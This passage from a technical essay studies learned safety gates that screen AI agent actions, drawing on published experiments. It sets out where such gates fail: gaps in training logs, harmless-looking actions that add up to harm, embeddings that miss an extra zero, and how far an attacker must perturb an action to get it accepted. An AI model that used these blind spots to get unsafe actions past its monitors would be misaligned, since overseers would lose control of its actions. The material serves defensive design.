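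The nearest accepted schedule, about (1.39, 1.39) with a total of 2.78, would have been worse. The decoder did not return it only because its third step is approximate. A method that finds the smallest change ends on the boundary of the learned region, where errors in the boundary matter most. An operator who repairs actions should therefore move them well inside the region.

The 2013 decoder also moves schedules that were already inside the region, because it has to map the whole space of schedules onto the feasible part. That helps a search program, but a gate should run the decoder only on rejected actions.

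### What the scheduling tests measured

Bremer and Sonnenschein first tested the 2013 decoder on two artificial two-dimensional regions, one shaped like two bananas and the other like two rings. They used two standard search programs to look for the best point in each region. All the solutions found with the decoder were valid, compared with 83% to 98% of those found with penalties, depending on the program and the region. But a solution counted as valid if it was inside the learned region, and they acknowledge that any inaccuracy in that region carries over to the decoder.

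They also tried an eight-dimensional region shaped like a stretched ellipse. The search did better using the decoder with 5 candidate solutions than using penalties with 200. The repair took longer than it did for the two bananas, and its third step needed 36 repetitions on average instead of 7.

In a test on simulated plants, both methods matched the target about equally well. However, the temperatures in the hot-water stores showed that some of the schedules found with penalties, but none from the decoder, were infeasible. This is better evidence than the artificial tests because it involves the physical constraint, but it is a single example that the paper calls typical.

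The 2012 tests were larger. The biggest coordinated 750 plants over 96 intervals, which meant choosing 72,000 values. For 10 plants over 96 intervals, the total missed the target by 0.049 kilowatts on average, and the agents took half a second to agree once they had their models. For 100 plants over 32 intervals, the average miss was 1.05 kilowatts. These figures measure how closely the plans met the target, but a plan can meet it exactly even if some plants can't carry it out.

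### Longer schedules and uncertain forecasts

Repair gets harder as schedules get longer. Hinrichs and colleagues planned a day for 10 plants, with 200 feasible schedules per plant as training examples. They planned the day's 96 intervals either all at once or in pieces of 2, 8, 24 or 48 intervals. Each piece started from the plant's state at the end of the previous one, and the agents refitted SVDD for each piece. With two-interval pieces, the plants almost always met the target exactly. The error grew with the length of the pieces and was usually largest for the undivided day.

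They attribute this to SVDD needing exponentially more examples as the number of intervals grows, and to the decoder becoming less accurate. They warn that infeasible schedules may then pass as feasible, although the experiment measured only the distance from the target. But the plants that stayed off until no feasible schedule remained were planning in short pieces of two intervals, and the problem disappeared with longer pieces.

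Another weakness is that the boundary strictly accepts or rejects each schedule based on a forecast. If the store is cooler than expected when the schedule starts, an accepted schedule may no longer work. Bremer and Lehnhoff, in *Modeling Uncertainty in Support Vector Surrogates of Distributed Energy Resources* (2016), give each training schedule a confidence κ, the share of varied starting conditions under which the plant can still run it. They weight each schedule's penalty in the SVDD fit by κ, changing C Σ ξᵢ to C Σ κᵢ ξᵢ, so a schedule that works in only a fifth of the variations incurs a fifth of the original penalty for falling outside the sphere.

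This was tested on a simulated water boiler with one-hour schedules. The forecast hot water use was 90 to 180 kilojoules per interval, and actual use departed from the forecast by varying amounts. The table shows how often the decoder produced a schedule that the boiler could not run.

| Typical forecast error per interval | Infeasible repairs, ordinary SVDD | Infeasible repairs, weighted SVDD |
|---|---|---|
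| 9 kJ | 7.4% | 0.3% |
| 18 kJ | 35.0% | 2.5% |
| 27 kJ | 52.4% | 9.8% |
| 45 kJ | 73.8% | 59.4% |
| 67.5 kJ | 84.2% | 80.4% |

Checking schedules was much more robust than repairing them. At an error of 18 kilojoules, ordinary SVDD still recognised 97% of the feasible schedules, but 35% of its repairs failed. This is probably because repaired schedules lie near the boundary, where a small change in conditions can make them infeasible.

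The weighting also reduced false rejections, but it did little against false acceptances, which matter more for a gate. At the largest error tested, 135 kilojoules, it raised the share of feasible schedules recognised from about 31% to 51%. As forecasts got worse, the share of accepted schedules that were truly feasible fell by about the same amount with and without the weighting.

### Correcting actions in reinforcement learning

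Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied repair with other kinds of model. Dalal and colleagues put a "safety layer" between an agent and a simulated machine. It requires a measurable safety signal, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall. A small neural network learns from past data how strongly each part of an action will change that signal in the next step. If the signal is now c, the limit is L and the learned sensitivities are g, the layer predicts that an action u will bring the signal to c + g·u. The smallest correction that respects the limit is

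u′ = u − λg, where λ = max(0, (c + g·u − L) / (g·g)).

Suppose the layer has learned that each unit of the heating plant's output adds one unit to an empty store, so c = 0, g = (1, 1) and L = 2. For the schedule (1.5, 1.5), λ is 0.5 and the corrected schedule is (1, 1), exactly at the limit. The layer finds the line that SVDD missed because it uses measurements of the constrained quantity, whereas SVDD uses only the schedules people have run.

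Dalal and colleagues trained the layer on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each of four simple tasks, in which an agent had to move a ball or a spaceship without touching the walls. With the layer, the agents never broke a constraint in any of the ten training runs per task. Agents without the layer, which lost reward for approaching the walls, kept hitting them. The formula assumes that no more than one constraint matters at a time. It also looks only one step ahead, so the layer started correcting some distance before the wall to allow for momentum.

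*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested the method on a harder task, flying a simulated drone in a figure of eight, and the agent failed to learn the task. The paper's own filter uses a model of the drone's physics to simulate the next 20 steps and check that the drone can stay within its limits on position, speed and angle. If it can't, the filter makes the smallest change to the command that keeps the drone safe.

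Such filters are usually added after training, so the agent hasn't learned to work with them. It may keep steering toward a limit while the filter keeps correcting it, which makes the drone jerk. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore kept the filter on during training, started every flight from a state the filter could keep safe, and reduced the agent's reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction. Agents trained this way broke a constraint in 0.22% of training steps, compared with 82.8% for agents trained without a filter or penalty.

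They also tested removing the filter after training. The table gives the average score for following the path, out of a maximum of 250.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

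With a light penalty, the agents came to depend on the filter and could barely fly without it. A penalty weight of 10 removed the drop in the average score with almost no downside, although results without the filter varied widely. Even these agents broke constraints when the filter was off, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing it.

The same training could backfire with an SVDD gate, because a penalty for rejected actions teaches the agent to propose whatever the gate accepts, including unsafe actions inside a badly placed boundary. The drone's filter had less of this risk because it used an accurate physical model.

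Correcting an agent's actions can also cause trouble even when each correction is sensible. Chen, Dall'Anese and colleagues (2026) point out that a filter can make a stable controller settle in the wrong place, circle endlessly or drift without limit. The doctoral dissertation *predictive safety in reinforcement learning from mpc guidance to learned regulators* adds that fixed filters often make agents so cautious that they learn poorly. An operator should therefore test the agent and its correction rule together over whole tasks.

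### Removing unsafe choices before the agent decides

When there are only a few possible actions, the system can check them all first and let the agent choose among those that pass. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning Training through Transformers Filtering* (Fiorino, 2026) does this with a filter that closely resembles an SVDD gate because it learns only from safe behaviour. The filter is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It reads the states the agent has visited and gives each available action a probability of being safe. The system removes every action whose probability falls below a threshold, and the agent picks from the rest.

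Fiorino's first test was a grid of 25 squares with two fixed traps and one that moved in a regular cycle. An expert supplied 325 safe paths of 25 steps each. Only four of them reached the goal, and none took the shortest route. With the filter on, an agent trained for 35,215 steps without entering a trap and found the shortest route, which takes 8 steps. An agent that learned only from the expert's paths needed 17 steps. The filter let the agent improve on its examples, which the gate around the cautious operator's schedules would have prevented.

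The expert had deliberately covered as many safe squares and moves as possible. Fiorino notes that if the examples never entered a square that is dangerous only some of the time, the filter would treat it as always unsafe. In a second test, on a simulator of type 1 diabetes with random variation, the filter greatly reduced unsafe blood-sugar states but did not eliminate them.

The filter always permits at least one action, even if all five lead into a trap. Its five probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is always 0.2 or higher, which is above the threshold of 0.15. The grid test could not reveal this flaw. Fiorino reports that the filter never ran out of permitted actions and suggests human intervention if it does, but with these settings it cannot. SVDD scores each action separately, so it can reject all of them and trigger a request for help.

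A correcting filter can also learn from safe examples. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) repeatedly simulates an ordinary controller, learns to distinguish its paths from the expert's, and trains a filter on the result. The simulation supplies a second class of examples, so nobody has to record an accident, but some of the paths the method treats as suspect may be safe.

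### Why commands and emails are hard to repair

All the successful repairs above changed numerical values. The decoder's last step computes a weighted average of support vectors. The average of two heating schedules is still a schedule, though not always a feasible one, whereas the average of two text embeddings usually doesn't correspond to any text.

The system could instead substitute the recorded command whose embedding is closest, but that command could be useless or harmful. If an agent wants to delete a folder of old logs, the closest accepted command might list the contents of that folder, which is harmless but useless, or it might delete another folder that an earlier task no longer needed. The gate has good reason to accept the second command, but running it now could destroy someone's work.

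Small changes to text can also have large effects. The command `rm -r /tmp/build` deletes one temporary folder, but with an added space, `rm -r /tmp /build` deletes two entire directories. In an email, "we can refund you" and "we cannot refund you" differ by three letters. The smallest change to an action is useful only if small changes in its description produce small changes in its effect, which is roughly true of a heating schedule but often false of text.

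Repairing a message would also mislead the agent about what was sent. If the system sends a customer a different email from the one the agent wrote, the agent will plan its next steps around a promise the customer never received. The system would have to tell the agent about the change, so it is simpler to return the rejection and ask for a new draft.

Some requests from a language-model agent contain numbers that the system can safely reduce. Cutting a database query from 10,000 rows to 1,000 does little harm if the agent knows about it, but reducing a payment from $700 to $500 leaves a bill partly unpaid. The operator therefore has to decide for each field whether a smaller value still makes sense. If the rejected part is text, the system can offer a short list of pre-approved actions, pass the draft to a person or refuse it.

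## Where familiar and safe come apart

The learned region can differ from the safe set even with a clean log, a good description of each action and a carefully set threshold. This can happen without an attacker or any change in the agent or its tasks. Most of the resulting errors have partial remedies, but these all require information that the feasible examples don't contain.

### Holes and gaps between clusters

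The heating plant's gate accepted (1.2, 1.2) because its boundary extended past the outermost examples. A gate can also accept unsafe values that lie between examples. Suppose a plant must either stand idle or produce at least 1.3 kilowatts, because anything in between damages the burner. The log contains two outputs, 0 and 1.3. With a kernel width of 1, an output of 0.65 scores 0.655 against a threshold of 0.592, so the gate accepts it. With a width of 0.8, the same output scores 0.517 against a threshold of 0.536, so the gate rejects it.

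For two examples a distance g apart and a kernel of width s, each example has weight ½, so the threshold is ½(1 + exp(−g²/s²)). The score halfway between them is exp(−g²/(4s²)), which reaches the threshold whenever g is less than about 1.56s. More examples change this figure, but SVDD still accepts points in gaps that are narrow compared with the kernel width.

*Obey validity limits of data-driven models through topological data analysis* (Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues, 2021) looks for such gaps before fitting a boundary. It uses persistent homology, which links every pair of examples closer together than some distance ε and then gradually increases ε. At first every example is a separate piece. As ε grows, the pieces join, and rings of linked examples form around empty areas and later fill in. Pieces that stay apart over a long range of ε indicate separate clusters, and a ring that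 lasts over a long range indicates a hole. The method also works on data with too many dimensions to plot.

They wanted to protect optimisation programs from bad models. Engineers often train a model on plant data and let a program search for the settings with the best predicted result, but the search can end up where the model has no data and is badly wrong. If persistent homology finds a hole or separate clusters, Schweidtmann and colleagues confine the search with a one-class support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which gives the same boundary as SVDD. Otherwise they use the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that holds all the data. (Their text describes the kernel parameter γ the wrong way round. A larger γ makes the boundary tighter.)

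The two boundaries were compared on eight two-dimensional data sets. For each data set, a neural network was trained to imitate a known function, and the region inside each boundary was searched for the network's lowest output. The table shows the network's error at the point where each search ended.

| Shape of the data | Error with convex hull | Error with one-class machine |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 8.52 | 0.11 |
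| Two circles | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with a hole | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with a hole | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Oval | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second box | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The largest error occurred on the banana-shaped data, which has a dent but no hole. Persistent homology doesn't detect dents, so the proposed procedure would have chosen the convex hull. An operator should therefore fit SVDD regardless of the persistent homology result, and use that result to decide where to check the boundary.

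Schweidtmann and colleagues also analysed about 9,000 records, each with 20 numbers, from a unit that recovers sulfur from refinery gas. They found several lasting holes and a separate cluster in the data. They then computed one control setting inside the learned boundary, but without a physical model of the unit they could not test how such a controller would perform over time. Their boundary marks where a model's predictions are reliable, but a unit can be unsafe even where those predictions are excellent.

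If the learned region covers a hole in the recorded data, the gate can accept actions that are far from every recorded one. To find these, the operator can generate random points inside the region, sort them by distance to the nearest example, and ask an engineer whether the most isolated ones are safe. If they aren't, the operator can narrow the kernel or add a rule that rejects any action too far from its nearest feasible example.

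### Safe actions that nobody recorded

An empty area in the log may also be safe. If the plant could run at any output, and nobody had needed one between 0 and 1.3, the log and all the scores would be the same as before. Narrowing the kernel would then block a useful output instead of a damaging one.

When the log lacks some kinds of safe action, the gate wrongly rejects them, and these rejections cluster in a few kinds of task. Calibration doesn't reveal the problem, because the calibration examples come from the same log and lack the same actions. The operator can still estimate the chance that the next action will be of a kind the log doesn't contain. The method, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is to sort the log into kinds of action, count the kinds that occur exactly once and divide by the total number of actions. If 200 kinds occur once in a log of 10,000 actions, the chance is about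 2%. The true chance will be higher if the agent is more inventive than whoever produced the log.

A tighter boundary can exclude more behaviour that is safe but unfamiliar. In *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) enclosed recorded behaviour in boxes and trained simulated robots to stay inside them. Deeper trees produce more restrictive boxes, which often reduced violations of the true constraints. But these boxes could also reduce the robots' reward by ruling out regions that were absent from the demonstrations but not necessarily unsafe.

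To extend the region, the operator needs new evidence that the missing actions are safe, such as a simulator run or a supervised trial where a mistake would do little harm. The operator can then add each approved action to the log, with enough copies that SVDD has to include it.

### Ordinary actions that add up to harm

Suppose an agent pays suppliers, and its log contains many payments between $100 and $500. One afternoon it pays the same supplier $400 forty times. If the gate receives only the amount and the supplier, every payment gets the same score, so the gate accepts all forty, a total of $16,000. In another case, an agent opens a confidential file and then emails a summary to an outside address. The agent often does each of these things, and only the combination leaks information.

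An operator who investigates such an incident will find that every action was comfortably inside the boundary.

The simplest remedy is to give the gate running totals. If it also receives the amount paid to the supplier that day, the fortieth payment brings the total to $16,000, which is far from every example. For the leak, the system can set a flag to 1 once the agent has opened a confidential file. The totals have to cover every agent that uses the same account, or ten agents could make four payments each and keep their separate totals low. An agent that opens the file and sends the email 50 steps later would escape a window of the 20 most recent actions, but the flag would still be set.

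But the operator has to know which quantity to add up. A second SVDD model fitted to whole runs could catch combinations that nobody anticipated. It would need many more examples, though, and a run may not look unusual until the harm is done.

### Actions that leave no safe way out

An action that breaks no rule can still make a later violation certain. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a simulated web shop where an agent had to get a shopping cart under $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. Every removal lowers the total, but in one run a Llama model removed the wrong items and reached checkout with expensive ones still in the cart.

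Suppose a smaller cart holds items costing $30, $25, $20, $5, $5 and $5, and the agent may remove two. If it removes a $5 item first, the lowest total it can then reach is $55. The agent has failed after one step, although the cart is cheaper than before and another removal remains.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define what a gate would need to prevent this:

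- A set of states is control-invariant if, from every state in it, the agent can act so that it stays in the set forever, whatever chance events occur.
- Ω* is the largest control-invariant set that contains no failure states.
- An action is safe in a given state of Ω* if every state that could follow it is also in Ω*.
- A perfect safety filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged.

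Suppose the plant's store holds at most 2 units of heat and the house draws 0.5 units an hour. Once started, the plant must run for three hours, producing 1 unit an hour, so a full run adds 1.5 units to the store. If the store already holds 1 unit, it is full after two hours and overloads in the third. If overloads are the only failure, starting is safe only when the store holds 0.5 units or less. A gate that checks only the next hour would allow a start at any level up to 1.5 units.

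Oh and colleagues prove that an agent that learns behind a perfect filter, and keeps the filter afterwards, never enters a failure state. In the long run it can also do as well as the best agent that never fails. The theorem assumes that the agent starts inside Ω*, that the environment's rules don't change, and that the filter never interferes with a safe action. The small circle around the cautious operator's schedules excludes some safe actions, so an agent trained behind it would never reach the most profitable safe schedule, (2, 0), however long it trained.

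Perfect filters are hard to compute. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard exact method handles no more than six continuous state variables, and their simulated car had more than 40 observations, so they tested two approximations. One used a neural network's estimate of whether the state was safe. It let some violations through during training, but fewer than occurred with either of two methods that had no filter. The other simulated taking each proposed action and then trying to stop the car, and allowed the action only if the attempt succeeded. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. This approach works because a stopped car stays safe, so the simulation can end once the car stops.

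An operator can apply this idea to a language-model agent by requiring a tested way to undo an action before the agent takes it. For example, the system could let an agent migrate a customer database only after the agent has backed it up and successfully restored the backup on another server.

Feasible examples can provide some foresight if the operator chooses them by how the whole run ended. A log of plant runs that ended well contains no start with 1 unit in the store, because those runs end badly even though nothing goes wrong at first. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, likewise require demonstrations that include no state from which failure is unavoidable. They then tested whether similarity to such demonstrations is enough to ensure safety.

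One of their filters estimates how likely the demonstrator would be to take an action in the current state and replaces unlikely actions. This is close to an SVDD gate that receives the state as input. The other filter learns a function that is positive in the demonstrated states and negative elsewhere, and it corrects any action that would make the function fall too fast as it approaches zero. For negative examples, Castañeda and colleagues took actions the demonstrator was unlikely to choose, predicted the state one step later and labelled it unsafe.

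The table shows the share of time that a simulated robot or car spent in collision or, for the robot, outside the room.

| Filter | Robot in a room | Car in a corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 81.0% |
| Familiarity, loose threshold | 35.6% | 21.9% |
| Familiarity, medium threshold | 13.9% | 14.4% |
| Familiarity, strict threshold | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Forward-looking | 0.3% | 1.6% |

In the corridor, the forward-looking filter also changed the car's commands less than half as much as the familiarity filter did, even though it worked from camera images and the familiarity filter had the true positions. But the familiarity filter tried 200 random actions at each step, and if none was familiar enough, the system carried out the original command unchanged. A gate that stopped the car instead might have done better. The forward-looking filter has no formal guarantee either, because training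 enforces its conditions only at sampled points.

Pandya and colleagues trained their guardrail on outcomes instead of demonstrations. It estimates the smallest margin to failure over the rest of the run, assuming the agent does its best to avoid failure from now on:

V = max over policies of (min over time of the margin to failure).

A negative value means failure is unavoidable. A small language model learned to estimate this value from text descriptions of a simulated road and to steer away from danger. When it controlled the car throughout, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for the best of five larger models without this training. In the web shop, it succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training.

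The driving model was much weaker as a gate. It would have accepted 44% of the actions after which its own attempt to recover failed. A monitor trained only to predict whether the next step would cause a crash often raised the alarm too late for any recovery, so pairing it with a policy that drove well on its own barely helped. Pandya and colleagues' method also needs a simulator that reliably reports whether a run was safe, which many agent tasks lack.

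### Why feasible examples cannot bound false acceptances

Suppose the plant's control panel has a dial that moves in steps of 0.1, so the operator's log contains outputs such as 0.6 and 0.7 but never 0.65. An AI agent can set the output directly, and it proposes (0.65, 0.6).

In world A, every schedule with a total of 2 or less is safe. World B has the same limit, but outputs between 0.64 and 0.66 also make a pipe vibrate until it cracks. The operator can't select those outputs in either world, so both worlds produce the same log, and any given method fits the same gate in both. That gate therefore either falsely accepts the proposal in world B or falsely rejects it in world A.

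If all the unsafe actions that the agent proposes in world B are of this kind, a gate that accepts them has a false-acceptance rate of 100%. The operator could not detect this error from the log, because the log would be identical if those actions were safe. A longer log from the same dial doesn't help, and neither does a calibration set of held-out feasible examples.

The same construction works against any other one-class method, unless the gate accepts nothing beyond the recorded actions. We pick an action that the gate accepts but the operator never takes, and imagine a world in which that action is unsafe. Baert and colleagues call constraint learning ill-posed for a similar reason, since many sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations.

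The argument fails if the operator eventually tries every safe action, because anything still missing from a very long log is then probably unsafe. But that is an assumption about where unsafe actions lie, and it can't be confirmed from the log.

### What an assumption about unsafe actions buys

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) make such an assumption explicit in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*. The examples come from an unknown distribution Q, and the operator chooses a reference distribution μ and a level ρ. The density h(x) measures how common x is under Q relative to μ, and x counts as anomalous if h(x) ≤ ρ. Many methods implicitly use a uniform μ.

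With μ fixed, the one-class problem becomes an ordinary two-class problem. The operator labels the real examples as normal, draws artificial examples from μ and labels them as anomalous. The real examples get a total weight of 1/(1 + ρ) and the artificial ones ρ/(1 + ρ). At any point x, the normal share of the weight is

h(x) / (h(x) + ρ),

which exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > ρ. A classifier trained on this weighted mixture therefore learns the region that the operator wanted. Its expected error is

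R = (1/(1 + ρ)) × Q(gate rejects) + (ρ/(1 + ρ)) × μ(gate accepts).

The operator can estimate the first part from held-out feasible examples and the second from new draws from μ. If unsafe actions follow μ, the second part contains the false-acceptance rate. If the gate rejects all of 3,000 artificial actions, which a computer can draw in moments, that rate is at most about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Choosing μ also supplies the density of unsafe actions, which Carlevaro and colleagues' ratio test requires and SVDD leaves out.

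The bound is only as accurate as the guess about how the agent's unsafe schedules are distributed. Suppose the plant's gate accepts every schedule in which both outputs are 1.2 or less. If the agent's unsafe schedules are spread evenly over all unsafe combinations with each output up to 2, the gate accepts 4% of them. If they are spread evenly over combinations just past the limit, with totals between 2 and 2.1, it accepts 18%. If they are all close to (1.1, 1.1), it accepts every one.

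A uniform μ is an even worse guess for text, because most random points in embedding space correspond to no sentence or command. A gate can reject nearly all of these points and still accept a harmful command that resembles a routine one.

Steinwart and colleagues tested their classifier on 16 months of network traffic from one computer, using a uniform μ. It had a much lower error R than a one-class support vector machine at nearly every level ρ. They acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair to the one-class machine, which doesn't use μ. The comparison also measured how well each method rejected artificial points, not real intrusions.

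They warn that a method can come close to the lowest possible R and still separate intrusions from normal traffic poorly if the operator guessed μ or ρ badly. For the same reason, they consider it almost impossible to generalise from a detector's results on one set of labelled anomalies to its performance on another. A gate's success against one collection of unsafe actions is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed against another.

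### What demonstrators chose not to do

A log of safe actions can contain evidence about unsafe ones if the people who produced it had a reason to break the constraints. Suppose heat again sells for 3 per unit in the first period and 2 in the second. The operator wants profit and runs the plant at (2, 0) every day, earning 6. The schedule (1.5, 1.5) would earn 7.5. The operator probably avoids it because they know it would break a constraint.

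Suppose the operator chooses each permitted schedule with probability proportional to exp(profit), and the candidates are (2, 0), (0, 2), (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 0). If all four are permitted, the operator chooses (2, 0) on 18% of days. If (1.5, 1.5) is forbidden, this rises to 88%, which makes ten days of (2, 0) in a row over eight million times as likely. But forbidding (0, 0), which earns nothing, changes the probability of those ten days by less than half a percent, so its absence from the log is hardly any evidence that it is unsafe.

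The inference relies on knowing what the operator wanted. If the operator cares more about a quiet life than about profit, the same ten days are weak evidence about the store. The inference also fails in the dial example, because the operator had no way to choose 0.65.

Baert and colleagues use this kind of inference to decide which learned rules to keep. They use a decision tree to enclose the demonstrations in boxes, then turn the space outside the boxes into candidate rules. Next, they train an agent that receives a penalty of 1 whenever it breaks any rule, and count how often it breaks each one. They discard the rules that the agent almost never breaks and keep those it often breaks in pursuit of reward, since the expert presumably had a reason to forgo that reward.

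For example, an agent has to cross a square from one corner to the opposite one while avoiding a forbidden rectangle that lies across the shortest path. The tree produces six rules, but only the one that covers the forbidden rectangle is kept.

The main tests used two simulated robots, a simple one called Point and a car. Each had to reach a goal or push a box to it while avoiding hazards. Baert and colleagues trained expert agents on the true constraints and used their behaviour as the demonstrations. Agents that learned the rules from these demonstrations came close to the experts' reward and cost, which measures violations of the true constraints. The table shows the results when the Point robot used rules from its own task or from the other task.

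| Rules learned from | Robot's task | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | Reaching the goal | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Pushing the box | Reaching the goal | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Pushing the box | Pushing the box | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Reaching the goal | Pushing the box | 0.6 | 54.5 |

The learned rules transferred poorly between the two tasks, although the hazards work the same way in both and the true constraints should transfer. The rules learned from pushing were so strict that the robot hardly ever reached the goal, and the rules learned from reaching the goal doubled the cost of pushing. The method had evidently learned behavior specific to each task along with the constraints. Even on the task where the rules were learned, the robot kept breaking the true constraints.

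Baert and colleagues also learned rules from recordings of traffic on German motorways. Simulated cars that followed these rules left the road and collided less often than cars trained with hand-written penalties. But one of these rules forbids speeds below 20.67 metres a second, about 74 kilometres an hour, so a car that always obeyed it could not stop behind an accident. Another rule, which they call debatable, pushes the car towards the left or middle lane.

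Part of their theoretical argument is also wrong. They claim that the boxes together form a convex region, which would mean the average of any two safe points is safe. In their own example, (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8) are both inside the boxes, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), breaks the one remaining rule. The error removes the claimed guarantee but doesn't affect the experimental results.

Discarding rules is riskier for a gate than for a single training task. An agent that pursues profit may never gain anything by switching off a smoke alarm, so the rule against it would disappear. If the agent later gets a different task, such as reducing noise complaints, switching off the alarm may help. An operator should therefore use the inference to sort rejected actions for review, not to delete parts of the boundary. If people had the means and the motive to take an action and never did, the reviewer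 should suspect a constraint. If they had no reason to take it, or no ability to, the log provides little evidence either way. This will often be the case with AI agents, which can do things no human operator could have tried, such as sending a thousand individually written emails in a minute.

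## Shifted inputs and deliberate attacks

A gate that works well when the operator fits it can still fail a month later because the agent gets new tasks, the systems it uses change, or someone tries to get an unsafe action past the boundary.

### Four kinds of change

Consider an agent that pays a company's suppliers, behind a gate fitted to a year of approved payments. Four things then happen:

- The company starts buying from a Japanese supplier, so the agent proposes its first payments in yen. These are new and harmless.
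- The agent proposes a payment to an account number from a scam email. This is new and unsafe.
- A thief takes over a regular supplier's bank account, and the agent keeps paying the usual amounts into it. The payments look familiar but are now unsafe because the context has changed.
- The agent proposes $40,000 instead of $4,000, and the encoder (the network that turns the text into numbers) gives both payments almost the same embedding. The payment looks familiar because the encoder has lost the difference.

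| Change | Gate's decision | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|
| New and harmless | Rejects | A run of similar rejections from a certain date, which reviewers overturn |
| New and unsafe | Rejects | Rejections that reviewers uphold |
| Familiar-looking, context changed | Accepts | Normal scores; the harm appears only in records of outcomes, such as a supplier's complaint |
| Familiar-looking, difference lost | Accepts | Normal scores, but the raw text differs from that of the nearest recorded action |

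The boundary handles only the scam payment correctly, by rejecting it. It also rejects the payments in yen, because they too are far from the examples, so a person has to tell them apart from the scam. The stolen account and the extra zero don't cause a rejection. To find the extra zero, the operator has to store the raw text of each action along with its embedding, then search for accepted actions whose embeddings nearly match a recorded action's but whose amounts don't.

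Encoders often lose such differences. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 text-embedding models could pick out the text with the right numerical details. They succeeded 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and did no better than guessing on four-digit whole numbers. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embeddings fail even a simple example of negation. *Sentence Smith* (2025) changed one aspect of a sentence at a time and found that models often missed negations and antonyms, although many handled negation moderately well. The model that ranked best on a widely used general benchmark came 20th in this test. An operator should therefore test an embedding on pairs from the agent's own work, such as the same payment with and without an extra zero.

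### A monitor for a cyber-defence agent

The context can also change because an opponent changes tactics. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2025) tested a monitor for such changes on an agent that defends a simulated network of 13 machines. At each step, the agent chooses one of 145 actions, such as inspecting a machine, setting up a decoy or restoring a machine to a known safe state. An attacker tries to reach and disrupt a critical server.

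After each action, the monitor looks up the previous state, the action and the new state, and raises an alarm if that transition was too rare in training. Samaddar and colleagues used two attackers. Meander takes over all the machines in one part of the network before moving to the next, while B-line starts with knowledge of the network and goes straight to the critical server. They ran the defender against each attacker for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps and built a separate monitor for each from the resulting million transitions. Collecting the data took about 27 hours per attacker.

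They then ran 1,000 new episodes against each attacker. The table shows how many contained at least one alarm.

| Alarm if the transition's frequency in training is at most | Meander | B-line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never seen) | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

These are effectively false alarms, because the monitors had trained on the same attackers. If the frequencies are shares of all million training transitions, the threshold of 0.00001 flags any transition that occurred ten times or fewer. Each such transition is rare, but there are so many that almost every episode contains one. Samaddar and colleagues therefore used a threshold of zero for the other tests.

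In those tests, the attacker started as Meander and switched to B-line at a random moment. The researchers report that the monitor raised an alarm at the next step. If the defender restored the affected machine and then switched to its defence against B-line, the monitor raised zero to two alarms per episode. If the defender switched without restoring the machine, the network kept entering states that were not in the monitor's training data. The researchers also removed everything the system had learned about B-line, to simulate an unknown attacker. The monitor still detected the change of attacker quickly, but it raised many more alarms afterwards because the defender had no suitable policy to switch to.

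This setup differs considerably from an SVDD gate on a language-model agent. The monitor checks an action's result, so it can't block the action. It also looks for exact matches, which works because the simulated network reaches only a small share of its possible states. A language-model agent may never see exactly the same web page twice. But the test does show a change that a gate receiving only the defender's actions would miss, since restoring a machine looks the same whoever the attacker is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) accordingly defines unfamiliarity in reinforcement learning by the agent's interactions with its environment. A more elaborate check may add little. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that comparing the likelihood of each transition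 with that of its reverse did not improve detection.

### How far a rejected action has to move

An attacker may be able to alter an action slightly, or alter the web page or sensor reading that the gate receives with it. For a fixed gate with a Gaussian kernel, the operator can calculate how large a change is needed to turn a rejection into an acceptance.

The similarity of an action to a support vector at distance d is exp(−d²/s²). As d changes, the similarity changes at a rate of

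(2d/s²) exp(−d²/s²).

This rate is highest at d = s/√2, where it equals √2 e^(−1/2)/s, or about 0.858/s. The score is a weighted average of such similarities, so it can't change by more than 0.858/s for each unit that the action moves. If a rejected action scores m below the threshold, the gate will still reject it after any move shorter than

m·s / 0.858.

With s = 2, the heating plant's gate gives the schedule (1.9, 1.9) a score of 0.347 against a threshold of 0.520. The margin of 0.173 gives a radius of about 0.40, so no change smaller than that, in any direction, gets the schedule accepted. The schedule (1.5, 1.5) has a margin of only 0.035 and a radius of 0.08.

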